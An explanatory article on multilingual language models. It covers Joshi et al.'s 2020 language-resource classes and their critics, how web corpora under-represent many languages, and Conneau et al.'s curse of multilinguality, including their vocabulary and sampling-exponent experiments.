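# Why language models serve some languages worse: Joshi et al.'s language classes, web data and the curse of multilinguality

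## How Joshi et al. sorted the world's languages into six classes

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. These models can answer questions, translate and write computer code, but they do this far better in English than in most of the world's 7,000 or more languages. Researchers explain the difference mainly by how much data exists in each language and how much one model can hold when it learns many languages at once. Two 2020 papers shaped these explanations. Conneau and colleagues measured how adding languages affects a model of fixed size. Joshi, Santy and colleagues, in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, sorted about 2,500 languages into six classes according to the data available in each.

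Joshi and colleagues begin by comparing Dutch and Somali. By their figures, Dutch has about 29 million native speakers and Somali about 18 million, so the two communities are not very different in size. But Dutch Wikipedia had 2 million articles and Somali Wikipedia had 5,500. Two large catalogues of research datasets listed 69 items for Dutch and 2 for Somali.

Wikipedia articles are unlabelled data, or text without human annotation. A model reads such text during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it repeatedly predicts a missing or next token (a word or part of a word) and adjusts after each mistake. Nobody has to annotate the text because it already contains the right answer. Given enough text, a model learns spelling, grammar and a good deal of general knowledge, but most words of a language hardly occur in 5,500 short articles.

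The catalogued datasets contain labelled data, which is text or speech to which people have added answers, categories, translations or transcripts. Developers use it to teach a pretrained model a particular task and to test the model. Because Somali has only two such datasets, a developer may be unable to measure how badly a model handles the language.

Earlier systems needed labelled data in every language they served. By 2020, multilingual models, which keep many languages in one set of parameters, had begun to change this. They could learn a task from labelled examples in English and then perform it in a language for which they had only raw text to train on. Joshi and colleagues wanted to know which languages would gain if this technique worked as hoped. A language with plenty of raw text but little annotation stood to gain a lot, while one with neither would fall further behind. Their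 classification therefore has two axes, the amount of raw text and the amount of labelled data.

### Counting datasets and pages

One axis shows the number of labelled datasets in the catalogues of the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC) and the European Language Resources Association (ELRA), and the other shows the number of Wikipedia pages. Each dataset counts once, whatever its size.

Joshi and colleagues counted datasets because adding up their sizes would mean very little. A translation system may need millions of sentence pairs, while a question-answering system manages with about 100,000 examples, and speech data is measured in hours. They also assumed that each dataset represents a certain amount of effort put into a language. The drawback of this method is that a corpus of a few hundred sentences counts as much as one of several million. They chose the two catalogues because the datasets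 there meet known quality standards and earlier research had used them, and passed over broader collections such as PanLex, a database of word translations. They used Wikipedia because it was free and easy to obtain, and because multilingual BERT, a prominent model of the time, had been trained on it.

They then plotted the languages on the two axes and divided them into six groups.

| Class | Name | Data | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
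|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Almost none of either kind | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Bora | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Some raw text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Fijian, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | A small set of labelled datasets | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Much raw text, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Cebuano, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
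| 4 | The Underdogs | Raw text on a par with class 5, less labelled data | Russian, Dutch, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | The Winners | Abundant data of both kinds | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

The table covers 2,485 languages, and 97% of them are in classes 0 and 1. Joshi and colleagues thought a recovery was "probably impossible" for class 0, since there is nothing to pretrain on. They were most hopeful about class 3, because the new models could already use its raw text.

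The paper gives no numerical cut-offs between the classes, which matters for most of the later criticism. Readers can look up a language in the published list, but they can't calculate the class of a language that is missing from it or work out how many new datasets would move Somali up from class 1.

The classes also differ in grammar. The World Atlas of Language Structures describes languages by 192 features, such as the order of verb and object, and divides these into 1,139 categories. Joshi and colleagues found 549 categories that occur in classes 0 to 2 but not in classes 3 to 5. This is partly because the upper three classes contain only 53 languages, which are unlikely to cover every rare construction. The concern is that a model trained on languages with plenty of data will fail on structures missing from its training data.

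Their example is Amharic, which has nine of these neglected categories, while Arabic, a related language, has none. In an earlier experiment by Artetxe and Schwenk, a multilingual model that had to match English sentences with their translations got 60.7% wrong for Amharic and 7.8% wrong for Arabic. This is weak evidence about the effect of grammar, because Arabic is in class 5 and Amharic in class 2, and the difference in data could produce the same result. The number of neglected categories also doesn't track the error rates in the paper's other examples. Breton has seven and an error rate of 83.5%, while Kabyle has eight and an error rate of 39.1%.

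Joshi and colleagues also measured research attention. They ranked languages by how many papers at each conference mention them, then averaged the ranks within each class, giving most weight to the highest ranks. At ACL, the field's leading conference, the average rank is 3 for class 5, 20 for class 4, 63 for class 3, 157 for class 2, 372 for class 1 and 725 for class 0. The 2,191 languages in class 0 cannot all rank near the top, but the differences are also large among classes 2, 3 and 4, which are similar in size. Classes 1 to 4 ranked higher at LREC, a conference devoted to language resources, than at ACL, but class 0 did not.

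### What the counts leave out

A catalogue lists only the datasets that somebody has registered. Tan and Duan (2026), in *Beyond Catalogue Counts*, measured how much catalogues omit. Of the 200 most widely spoken languages, 118 had no dataset in the LDC catalogue or the LRE Map, ELRA's register, and another 23 had fewer than one per ten million speakers. For these 141 languages, they searched the research literature, used a language model to pick out dataset citations, and checked all 812 candidates by hand. They ended with 609 distinct datasets in 53 languages.

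Tan and Duan found 196 Indonesian resources in use. The LRE Map lists 31, and even NusaCrowd, a catalogue that Indonesian researchers built for their own region, lists only 137. Nepali rose from none in the LRE Map to 30 in Tan and Duan's count, while Somali rose only from 2 to 6.

Data is still scarce despite these figures. The search found nothing for 88 of the 141 languages, and only 356 of the 609 datasets had a working public link. Its totals are a lower bound, since it started with at most 400 papers per language, nearly all in English, and found one Cebuano dataset where the LDC lists three. Given these figures, a low catalogue count is not proof that nobody has worked on a language.

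The Wikipedia axis has the opposite fault, most clearly for Cebuano. About 20 million people speak Cebuano, mostly in the southern Philippines, and its Wikipedia is the second largest in the world, with some 6 million articles. *Wikipedia's largest non-English version was created by a bot* (Phiddian, 2025) traces this size to Lsjbot, a program written by Sverker Johansson, a Swedish linguist whose wife is a native Cebuano speaker. Lsjbot inserted facts from biology and geography databases into a few hundred sentence templates. Volunteer editors found grammatical and sometimes factual errors in the articles but were far too few to correct them. Cebuano Wikipedia gets tens of thousands of page views a month from the Philippines, compared with more than 100 million for English Wikipedia.

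The bot's articles are probably why Cebuano is in class 3, though Joshi and colleagues do not explain individual placements. Cebuano has three catalogued labelled datasets and Somali has two, yet Cebuano is two classes higher. It already had more than 5 million articles before 2020, roughly a thousand times as many as Somali. Joshi and colleagues describe class 3 languages as having a thriving online community, which fits Hebrew but not Cebuano. The articles are also much less useful as training material than their number suggests, because they repeat the same few hundred sentences with different names.

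Cebuano is an extreme case but not the only one. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026), a comparison of Wikipedia's language editions, flagged articles that came from Wikipedia's translation tool or mainly from accounts with bot-like names. It flagged 44 of 106 Swahili articles, or 41.5%, against 15% in Hindi, 13% in Vietnamese and 7% or less in most European editions. A translated article may be good text, but the page count overstates how much original Swahili prose there is.

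More than 4,500 of the world's languages are in none of the six classes. Keet and Khumalo (2023), in *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks*, call them an implicit seventh class, the "not even considered". One of them, Mpiemo, has a working part-of-speech tagger. Spelling also causes gaps. The list has "Mbosi" but not the variants Mboshi and Embosi, so a search for mentions would miss a 2018 paper on Mboshi.

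Keet and Khumalo object to any classification based on counting. They propose five levels, from very low-resourced to very high-resourced, and assign each language to a level using eleven features of its situation. These include whether it has a usable grammar, a collection of more than 100,000 tokens of text, and a spellchecker. This scheme better reflects the problems developers encounter, such as scanning software that "corrects" Zulu words into English ones, but unlike a count, it requires expert judgement for every language.

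Part of the trouble is that "low-resource" has several meanings. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 papers that use the term and found four. The first is about a language's social and political position, such as its exclusion from schools or government. The second is a shortage of people and equipment, such as trained linguists or internet access. The third is a lack of data, grammatical descriptions or software. The fourth is about how much say speakers have in what developers build for them. Lack of labelled data was the most common criterion, at 39.8%.

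The distinction matters in practice because languages in the same class can need quite different help. Nigatu and colleagues compare two members of class 1, Cherokee and Greenlandic. Cherokee is endangered, with around 2,000 speakers, while Greenlandic has about 50,000 and is the official language of Greenland. Yet Cherokee has better digital support. A project collecting new text could recruit writers far more easily in Greenland than among the Cherokee.

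### Schemes based on web text

Several researchers still sort languages into classes but use a different measure. Adelani (2022), in *Natural Language Processing for African Languages*, argues that Wikipedia is now a poor guide to unlabelled data because models no longer depend on it. Multilingual BERT was trained on about 100 gigabytes of Wikipedia text, while XLM-R, which Conneau and colleagues built soon afterwards, was trained on 2.4 terabytes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

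Adelani therefore reassigns languages by their size in CC100-XL, a corpus drawn from that archive, and unlike the 2020 paper he gives cut-offs. Class 5 begins above 50 gigabytes, class 4 above 5 gigabytes, class 3 above 500 megabytes and class 2 above 50 megabytes. Class 1 includes languages with more than 5 megabytes or with a Wikipedia of any size, and class 0 includes the rest. Somali moves from class 1 to class 3 because it has 1,560 megabytes of web text, compared with 10.7 megabytes of Wikipedia. Swahili and Amharic move from class 2 to class 3, while Wolof and Setswana drop from class 2 to class 1.

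The revised classes are less precise than they seem. Adelani notes that web corpora for African languages contain a lot of noise, and their size depends heavily on how strictly the compilers filter. Swahili has about 3 gigabytes in CC100-XL but only 1.3 megabytes in OSCAR, a cleaner corpus from the same archive. Under the same cut-offs, OSCAR would put Swahili in class 1. The revision also stops counting labelled data. Somali rose to class 3 because it has more raw text than Wikipedia suggested, while its supply of annotated data hasn't changed.

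In *BYOL*, Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) call the 2020 taxonomy foundational but point out that it predates today's large language models. They instead sort languages into tiers by word count in FineWeb2, a cleaned corpus from Common Crawl that covers more than 1,000 languages, and match each tier with a method for adding its languages to a model.

| Tier | Words in FineWeb2 | Recommended approach |
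|---|---|---|
| Extreme-low | Up to 5 million | Translate the user's text into English, run the model, translate the answer back |
| Low | 5 million to 2 billion | Continue pretraining an existing model on cleaned and synthetic text |
| Mid | 2 billion to 100 billion | Light adaptation, for example to a special field |
| High | More than 100 billion | None needed; models already support the language well |

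Joshi and colleagues' classes describe the position of languages in research, whereas the tiers in *BYOL* are meant to help engineers choose what to do next. Zamir and colleagues tested the recommended methods on three languages. Continued pretraining and further training on instructions in Chichewa and Māori, both in the low tier, produced models that scored about 12% better on average than strong multilingual models across 12 benchmarks. For Inuktitut, in the lowest tier, going through English raised accuracy by about 14% compared with putting questions to the model directly. These results support the methods recommended for the two lower tiers, but they do not show that 5 million words is the right boundary, and Zamir and colleagues describe the boundaries as indicative.

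Other schemes use different criteria. *Massively Multilingual Adaptation of Large Language Models Using Bilingual Translation Data* (2025) has five tiers, and its "high" tier starts at 1 billion tokens, which includes Mongolian and Tajik. *NiuTrans.LMT* (2025) uses a language's share of CulturaX, another web corpus, with "high" above 1% and "low" at 0.1% or less. A language with 1.5 billion words of text would count as high-resource in the first scheme and low-resource in *BYOL*, so the label means little without the corpus and threshold.

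### The classes since 2020

The 2020 classes are still widely used, with no agreed successor, mostly as a rough way to group results. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) uses them to compare how well models check facts in different languages. *LingBench++* (2025) correlates translation scores with class, although some of the languages it tests, such as Southwestern Dinka, are not in the taxonomy. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a targeted training method helps most in the lower classes. It puts Maltese in class 1, but the original table puts it in class 2.

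*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a survey of models that grade other models' answers, treats classes 0 to 3 as low-resource and warns that the taxonomy may understate the resources available today. It also notes that Basque is in class 4, although every surveyed paper that covers Basque describes it as low-resource. Such mismatches may not matter much for a broad trend across dozens of languages, but they do matter for a decision about one language.

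Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, find that the gap between the classes has widened since 2020. They used copies of Hugging Face, the main website where developers share models and datasets, archived each December from 2020 to 2025. English gained up to 50,000 new models in a year, while languages at the bottom, such as Kwangali in Namibia and Wolaytta in Ethiopia, gained about four. The number of speakers explains only about 30% of the variation. For example, Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million.

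Occhini and colleagues also checked whether large multilingual models, which may nominally cover hundreds of languages, skewed their results. Excluding these models increased the concentration. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 for perfect equality and close to 1 when one language has nearly everything, rose from 0.910 to 0.966.

These figures measure development effort, not quality. Occhini and colleagues acknowledge that the fifty-thousandth English model adds almost nothing for English speakers. A single good multilingual model, meanwhile, could help Somali speakers a great deal without changing these figures at all.

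## Why web text covers some languages and misses others

A model for Somali speakers needs Somali text, and most of the text in today's training corpora comes from the web. These corpora may contain little text in a language because its speakers write online in another one, the crawler misses their pages, software misidentifies the language, or filters discard much of the text that was collected.

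### From speakers to crawled pages

Tagalog has about 80 million speakers but accounts for only 0.010% of the pages in Common Crawl, a smaller share than Kyrgyz, which has 5 million speakers. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), who tested language models in 30 languages in *M-GATE*, point out that the Philippine web is largely in English. Many Tagalog speakers are online, but much of what they read and write there is in English, so it doesn't add to a Tagalog corpus.

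The crawler then finds only some of the pages that do exist. Common Crawl describes each monthly archive as a sample of the web, and counted 2.10 billion pages in the June 2026 archive. The crawler starts from a list of addresses and follows links. For one release, Common Crawl started mainly from the homepages of the top 60 million hosts and domains and went at most six links deep. A crawler that works this way can easily miss a village news site that nobody links to.

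Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always leaned towards English. It has added pages in 130 less-represented languages to the list its crawler starts from, and it asks speakers to send in more. Thom Vaughan, an engineer at the Common Crawl Foundation, reported in 2025 that 67 volunteers had supplied over 4,700 addresses of pages in languages other than English. Each address can lead the crawler to others, but the number supplied is still small compared with 2 billion pages.

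### Guessing the language of a page

Web pages have no reliable language label, so software has to infer the language from the text. Common Crawl uses a program called CLD2, which recognises 160 languages. A page in any of the thousands of other languages gets a wrong label or none.

*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested CLD2 and seven other programs on real web text. More than 80 volunteers, mostly language-technology researchers, marked which lines of crawled pages were in languages they knew, producing a test set of 373,230 lines in 109 languages. The score is F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a program misses text in a language or mislabels other text as that language.

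GlotLID, the program with the widest coverage, scored 96.5 on professionally translated sentences and 68.6 on web text. CLD2 fell less, from 87.8 to 79.3, and had the best web score, but it supports only 68 of the 109 languages. These averages leave out unsupported languages. If those count as zero, GlotLID has the best web score, at 60.4, and CLD2 gets 49.5. Most programs did clearly worse on web text, though some of the drop may be because the two test sets cover different languages.

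Language identification programs mislabel web pages partly because they learn from much tidier writing. For most small languages, the only available training text is religious, usually the Bible, while web pages are full of slang, lists and scraps of other languages. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026), which announces a test set for these programs, describes one that labelled a row of French headings from an accommodation review as Maltese, and another that labelled an English newspaper citation as Dagbani, a language of Ghana.

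Such errors do the most damage to the smallest languages. Fijian makes up about 0.0001% of Common Crawl, or roughly 2,100 of its 2.10 billion pages. If a program wrongly labeled one in every 100,000 other pages as Fijian, it would add 21,000 false pages, and ten out of eleven pages labeled Fijian would be in another language. GlotLID's average rate of such errors was six in 100,000, across 1,351 languages and all the test sets combined.

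On a sample from all the test sets, GPT-5, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI in 2025, scored 91.8 in 76 widely supported languages, close to GlotLID's 93.5. In African languages it scored 66.6, compared with GlotLID's 90.6.

Even the web scores are probably too high. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used existing language identification programs to find text for the volunteers, so the test excluded any text that all the programs missed. Some volunteers had little to do because the programs had found so few documents in their language.

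### What filters discard

Compilers then remove spam, menus and duplicates, often with simple rules such as a minimum number of words. *DCAD-2000* (2025), which introduces a corpus of more than 2,000 languages, argues that fixed thresholds work inconsistently because average word counts differ widely between languages. A rule tuned on English may reject good text in Finnish or Inuktitut, which often use one word where English uses several. The compilers of FineWeb2 adjusted their thresholds for more than 1,000 languages, but this takes a lot of computing time.

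Compilers also differ in how strictly they filter by language, which is why corpora from the same archive can hold very different amounts of Swahili. Some keep only English. In the Hugging Face discussion *about language distribution*, the user Leon-Leee asked about one corpus's language mix, and its makers replied that they had discarded every Common Crawl page that their software did not identify as English.

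Ortiz Suarez and colleagues note that GlotLID tends to favour religious text when it sorts mixed web pages, so the text that survives in a small language may be mostly scripture.

### How much of the web is English

Common Crawl publishes the percentage of pages in each language, counting each page under the main language that CLD2 detects. A long article and a short notice count the same, and a page that mixes English and Tamil counts only for the language CLD2 lists first. In the March 2026 figures that Burkert and colleagues reproduce, English has 41.06% of pages, German 5.98%, Japanese 5.72%, Chinese 4.99%, Spanish 4.66% and French 4.61%. Their list leaves out Russian. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) identified the languages of 100,000 longer documents from Common Crawl, and Russian came second with 9.8%.

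Tamil has 85 million speakers but only 0.049% of pages, and Kinyarwanda has 13 million speakers but only 0.003% of pages. Icelandic has 370,000 speakers and 0.038% of pages, nearly as much as Tamil. Burkert and colleagues warn that CLD2 probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, so Tamil's true share may be somewhat higher.

Researchers disagree about how much of the web is English. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of the websites whose language W3Techs knew in August 2026. OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity online, puts English at about 20% of web pages in its *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026).

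OBDILCI counts each language version of a multilingual site separately. It estimates that 15% of sites are multilingual, with five languages each on average, which gives 1.6 versions per site across all sites. This way of counting explains only part of the disagreement. If half of 100 websites have an English version, then 50 of their 160 versions are in English, or 31%. Something else must explain the remaining gap between 31% and 20%, perhaps the choice of sites. That choice affects W3Techs' own results, which in March 2026 showed English on 58.6% of the top 1,000 sites and 47.3% of the top million.

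OBDILCI's *MECILDI on IA* (2026) also criticizes chatbots for repeating the W3Techs figure. All the chatbots questioned answered 50%, and most mentioned OBDILCI after the questioner called W3Techs unreliable. Their agreement after that prompt is not evidence for either figure. The archive's own 41% matters more for training data than either estimate because developers draw on the archive.

### Text per speaker in CC-100

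A language's share of pages doesn't measure how much text a model receives in that language. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019), the first version of the 2020 paper on the curse of multilinguality, lists the size of each language in CC-100, the corpus the researchers built from Common Crawl to train XLM-R. They identified each document's language and then filtered the documents with a separate language model for each language.

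Danish has 7,823 million tokens in CC-100 and Bengali has 525 million, one-fifteenth as many, although Bengali has far more speakers. The table compares other languages using the speaker numbers in *M-GATE*, which include second-language speakers.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl pages, March 2026 | CC-100 tokens (millions) | Tokens per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038% | 505 | 1,365 |
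| Finnish | 5.5 | 0.37% | 6,730 | 1,224 |
| Indonesian | 200 | 1.10% | 22,704 | 114 |
| German | 135 | 5.98% | 10,297 | 76 |
| English | 1,500 | 41.06% | 55,608 | 37 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049% | 595 | 7 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% | 556 | 7 |
| Assamese | 23.6 | 0.004% | 5 | 0.2 |

Finnish has about 175 times as many tokens per speaker as Tamil. Conneau and colleagues found that a model usually needs at least a few hundred megabytes of text to learn a language. Assamese has only about 100 megabytes.

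This table greatly understates how much English the archive holds, because Conneau and colleagues took English from a single crawl and every other language from twelve. English has 5.4 times as many tokens as German in CC-100. If twelve English crawls had held twelve times as much text, the ratio would have been about 65. Crawls overlap, so the real ratio would be lower, but still far above 5.4.

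Some of the token counts are also unreliable. The list gives Ukrainian 6.5 million tokens in 84.6 gigabytes, or about 14,000 bytes per token, which must be a misprint. File sizes aren't a reliable substitute because the standard encoding uses three bytes for a Bengali letter and one for most Danish letters. By file size, Danish has only five times as much text as Bengali.

### What developers put into their models

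Most developers do not publish the language mix of their training data. Takase and Honda estimated it by giving each model only a start-of-text marker, collecting 100,000 generated passages of 1,000 tokens, and identifying the language of each passage. They assumed that a model produces languages in roughly the same proportions as its training data.

They could check this on Llama 2, because its developer, Meta, had published the mix. The rank correlation between the estimated and published mixes was 0.77 for one size of the model and 0.80 for another, where 1 means the same order of languages. For three models with public training data, it was between 0.61 and 0.71. The method therefore recovers the order of languages fairly well, but a rank correlation is weak evidence that the percentages are right. The method also works less well on models trained further as assistants, and many commercial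 models are available only in that form.

| Source of text | English | Next largest language |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl sample | 43.0% | Russian, 9.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.3% | Chinese, 2.6% |
| Gemma 3 | 74.9% | Spanish, 6.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 73.4% | Chinese, 22.8% |

Gemma 3 comes from Google and Qwen 3 from the Chinese company Alibaba. If the estimates are roughly right, developers have made the imbalance considerably worse than it is in the archive. Russian, for example, falls from almost a tenth of the sampled documents to 1.3% or less in all three models.

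### How well the amount of text predicts performance

Burkert and colleagues compared each language's share of the web with translation quality in 53 models released up to June 2026. Each model translated the same English sentences into 29 languages and back, and three other language models scored how much of the meaning survived, from 0 to 1. These judges compared the original English with the back-translated English, so scoring didn't require any ability in the other language. On a sample of 300 items, the judges' average scores correlated at 0.78 with those of three professional linguists.

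Languages with a larger share of Common Crawl tended to have higher average translation scores. The scores correlated at r = 0.86 with the logarithm of that share, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. German scored 0.88, while Fijian (0.29), Quechua (0.30) and Guarani (0.31) were near the bottom. Between German and Fijian, each tenfold increase in share corresponds to about 0.12 points on average.

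Maltese has only 0.003% of pages but scored about 0.74. Burkert and colleagues suggest this is because Maltese is an official language of the European Union, which brings investment and carefully translated documents that are barely reflected in web page counts.

The relationship between a language's share of the web and its score also changes with the model, so a small share doesn't hold the score at one level. From the oldest models in the test to the newest, the average for the low-resource group rose from 0.33 to 0.51, while the high-resource average rose only from 0.82 to 0.85. The best recent models reach about 0.74 in the low-resource group.

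Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026), in *ALEE*, found a similar pattern in text embeddings, the lists of numbers that search engines use to compare the meanings of texts. They took an English sentence and its translation, then changed the English, for example by adding "not" or swapping who did what to whom. A good embedding model should place the translation closer to the original than to the altered version. Models tended to be more accurate in languages with more text in CC-100, with a rank correlation of 0.766 on one collection of translations and 0.733 on another. CC-100 is a sensible measure because five of the 14 models build on XLM-R.

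Neither result shows that more text alone would raise a language's score by the predicted amount, because languages with little text tend to have other disadvantages. Michail and colleagues found that models did worse in languages whose words they split into many small pieces, which happens more often when a language was rare in the data used to build the model's vocabulary. For one model with published training data, accuracy correlated more strongly with the amount of later, task-specific training data than with the amount of raw text.

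Similarity to English is another possible cause, since many languages with plenty of text are related to it. Burkert and colleagues tested part of this by leaving out all Indo-European languages, and the correlation hardly changed, at 0.84. Family ties therefore probably don't explain the whole pattern, but the test doesn't separate the effect of the amount of text from those of script, vocabulary or text quality. Some languages may also be harder to translate to and from English.

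Mathematics scores fit the pattern less well. Takase and Honda tested open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on school problems translated from English.

| Model | English | Russian | Japanese | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.0% | 86.0% | 75.6% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 95.6% | 86.4% | 77.6% | 83.2% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.8% | 62.4% | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.8% |

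English scores highest throughout, but Gemma 3 does better in Swahili than in Japanese, which has far more web text. The wording of the test may be part of the reason. When the worked examples in the prompt used English reasoning, Gemma 3's Japanese score rose to 81.2% and its Swahili score fell slightly.

The kind of task matters as well. Takase and Honda found that, across a range of models, scores on Japanese versions of general tests, including mathematics, rose with the total computing spent on training in any language. Scores on questions about Japanese culture rose with the computing spent on Japanese text. Models can apparently use arithmetic learned from English text to answer questions in Japanese, but they have to learn about Japanese culture, such as festivals, mostly from Japanese text.

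### Language and the use of AI

Poor performance may also keep people from using AI. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) compared 147 countries and territories using Microsoft's estimates of the share of working-age people who use AI. It classed a country as low-resource if its dominant language has little text in FineWeb2. In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people in these countries used AI, compared with 21.3% elsewhere.

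Much of this difference comes from factors other than language, because low-resource countries also tend to be poorer. When Misra and colleagues controlled for income per person, access to electricity and the internet, and the age of the population, the difference fell from 11.4 percentage points to 2.1 (95% confidence interval: 0.4 to 3.8). The remaining difference is about a fifth of the 10% rate of AI use in low-resource countries.

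That estimate is fragile. Three other statistical methods gave differences between 1.7 and 2.3 points, but two of the intervals just included zero. After weighting, the comparison group held only about as much information as 21 countries would. The controls also leave out education and literacy, and low levels of either could reduce AI use whatever languages the models support.

The classification of countries is rough too. Benin counts as high-resource and Côte d'Ivoire as low-resource, although French is the official language of both. Fiji counts as high-resource, even though Fijian had the lowest translation score in *M-GATE*.

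## What Conneau et al. found when one model learned more languages

A model can do fairly well in a language with little text if it also learns from other languages. Developers put many languages into a single model partly for this reason and partly because it costs less than building many separate models. *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild* (Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google translation system that handles 103 languages. Using a separate system for each pair and direction would require more than 10,000 systems.

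Lample and Conneau (2019), in *Cross-lingual Language Model Pretraining*, measured how much a language with little text can gain when a model also trains on other languages. Nepali Wikipedia had about 100,000 sentences, and Hindi Wikipedia about six times as many. A model trained on Nepali alone had a perplexity of 157.2 on Nepali text, which means it was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 157 equally likely tokens. Adding English text lowered this to 140.1, adding Hindi lowered it to 115.6, and adding both lowered it to 109.3. Hindi probably helped more because it shares a script and more than 80% of its tokens with Nepali. Researchers call such gains positive transfer.

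The opposite effect is interference, in which training on one language makes a model worse at another. A model has a fixed capacity, usually measured by its number of parameters, so adding languages leaves less for each. Arivazhagan and colleagues trained translation models of the same size on 10, 25, 50 and 102 languages besides English, then compared them on the ten languages they had in common. Translation quality fell for all ten as the number of languages grew, and it fell most for those with plenty of data.

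They also compared their full model with a separate system for each language pair, using BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. For translation into English, the full model scored 5.3 points higher on the 25 languages with the least data and 3.8 points lower on the 25 with the most.

### From 7 languages to 100

Conneau and colleagues tested whether the same trade-off appears when a model learns from raw text in each language, rather than from matched sentences as translation systems do. They trained masked language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens and are better suited to classifying text than to writing it. All the models had 12 layers, a width of 768 units and a shared vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. Each was trained on Wikipedia in 7, 15, 30, 60 or 100 languages. Every model learned English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Swahili and Urdu, so the models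 could be compared on these seven.

The test was XNLI, in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "You can leave" follows from "You don't have to stay there". Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) built XNLI from 2,500 English sentences. Crowdworkers wrote three partners for each sentence, one for each possible answer, and professional translators put the 7,500 pairs into 14 other languages. Random guessing gets about a third of the answers right. Two bilingual annotators who labelled a sample without training matched the agreed answer on 85% of the English pairs and 83% of the French ones.

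The models learned the task from labelled English examples, then answered in the other languages. Accuracy rose as the number of languages in the model increased from 7 to 15, especially in Swahili and Urdu, the two low-resource languages in the test. Beyond about 15 languages, accuracy fell in every language tested. Average accuracy was 71.8% for the 7-language model and 67.7% for the 100-language model. Models trained on Common Crawl followed the same trend.

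Conneau and colleagues named this pattern the curse of multilinguality. They defined it as the whole trade-off, in which adding languages helps the low-resource ones up to a point and then lowers performance overall. Later researchers mostly use the name for the decline alone.

### More capacity and a larger vocabulary

If the decline comes from too little capacity, a larger model should reverse it. Conneau and colleagues widened the network to 960 units for 30 languages and to 1,152 for 100. The 30-language model then matched the 7-language one, but the 100-language model still performed worse.

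The three models had about 200, 280 and 360 million parameters, according to the paper's formula and assuming that the inner layers widened in proportion. The largest therefore had less than twice as many parameters as the smallest, but covered 14 times as many languages. The test also lacked a widened 7-language model, which might have improved too. The result shows that extra capacity can make up for the loss from learning 30 languages, but not that a larger model loses nothing by learning them.

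Conneau and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to what they call vocabulary dilution. All the models had 150,000 vocabulary entries, an average of about 21,000 per language with 7 languages and 1,500 with 100, although related languages can share entries. A common word usually has its own entry, while the software splits a rare one into short pieces or even single letters. The model then has to process longer sequences and learn what each combination of pieces means.

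To test the effect of vocabulary size separately, Conneau et al. trained 100-language models with vocabularies of 32,000 to 256,000 entries, narrowing the network as the vocabulary grew so that the total number of parameters stayed the same. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, so at this model size, parameters improved accuracy more in the vocabulary than in the rest of the network. In a second test, they kept the network unchanged and enlarged the vocabulary from 128,000 to 512,000 entries. Accuracy rose by more than 3 points, but this result is harder to interpret because the change also added nearly 300 million parameters.

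Vocabulary size mattered less in translation. When Arivazhagan and colleagues doubled theirs from 32,000 to 64,000 entries, average scores changed by less than one BLEU point in every group of languages. But in *XLM-V*, Liang, Gonen and colleagues (2023) used a vocabulary of one million entries and got better results than XLM-R on every task they tried. The gains were largest in low-resource languages, at 11.2 points on a test of finding names in African languages and 5.8 points on a reasoning test in indigenous languages of the Americas. Liang, Gonen and colleagues also had languages with few words in common share fewer entries, so size may not explain the whole gain.

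### How often each language appears in training

Developers can also choose how much of the training text comes from each language. If they follow the amount of available text, the model hardly ever encounters the smallest languages. If they give every language an equal share, the model repeats the same few small-language texts over and over. Lample and Conneau used a rule that falls between these extremes:

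q_i = p_i^α / Σ_j p_j^α

Here p_i is language i's share of the available text, counted in sentences, and q_i is its share of the training samples. The sum in the denominator makes the q_i add up to 1. With α = 1, q_i equals p_i, and with α = 0 every language gets the same share. Conneau and colleagues used α = 0.3 for XLM-R.

For example, CC-100 has 55,608 million tokens of English and 17 million of Lao, a ratio of about 3,270 to 1. Raising this ratio to the power 0.3 reduces it to about 11 to 1. Lao still gets less training than English, but each Lao text comes up about 290 times as often as an English one.

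| α | English to Lao in training | Repetition of a Lao text, relative to an English one | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,270 to 1 | 1 | No adjustment |
| 0.7 | 290 to 1 | 11 | Multilingual BERT |
| 0.3 | 11 to 1 | 290 | XLM-R |
| 0.2 | 5 to 1 | 650 | Arivazhagan and colleagues' translation system |
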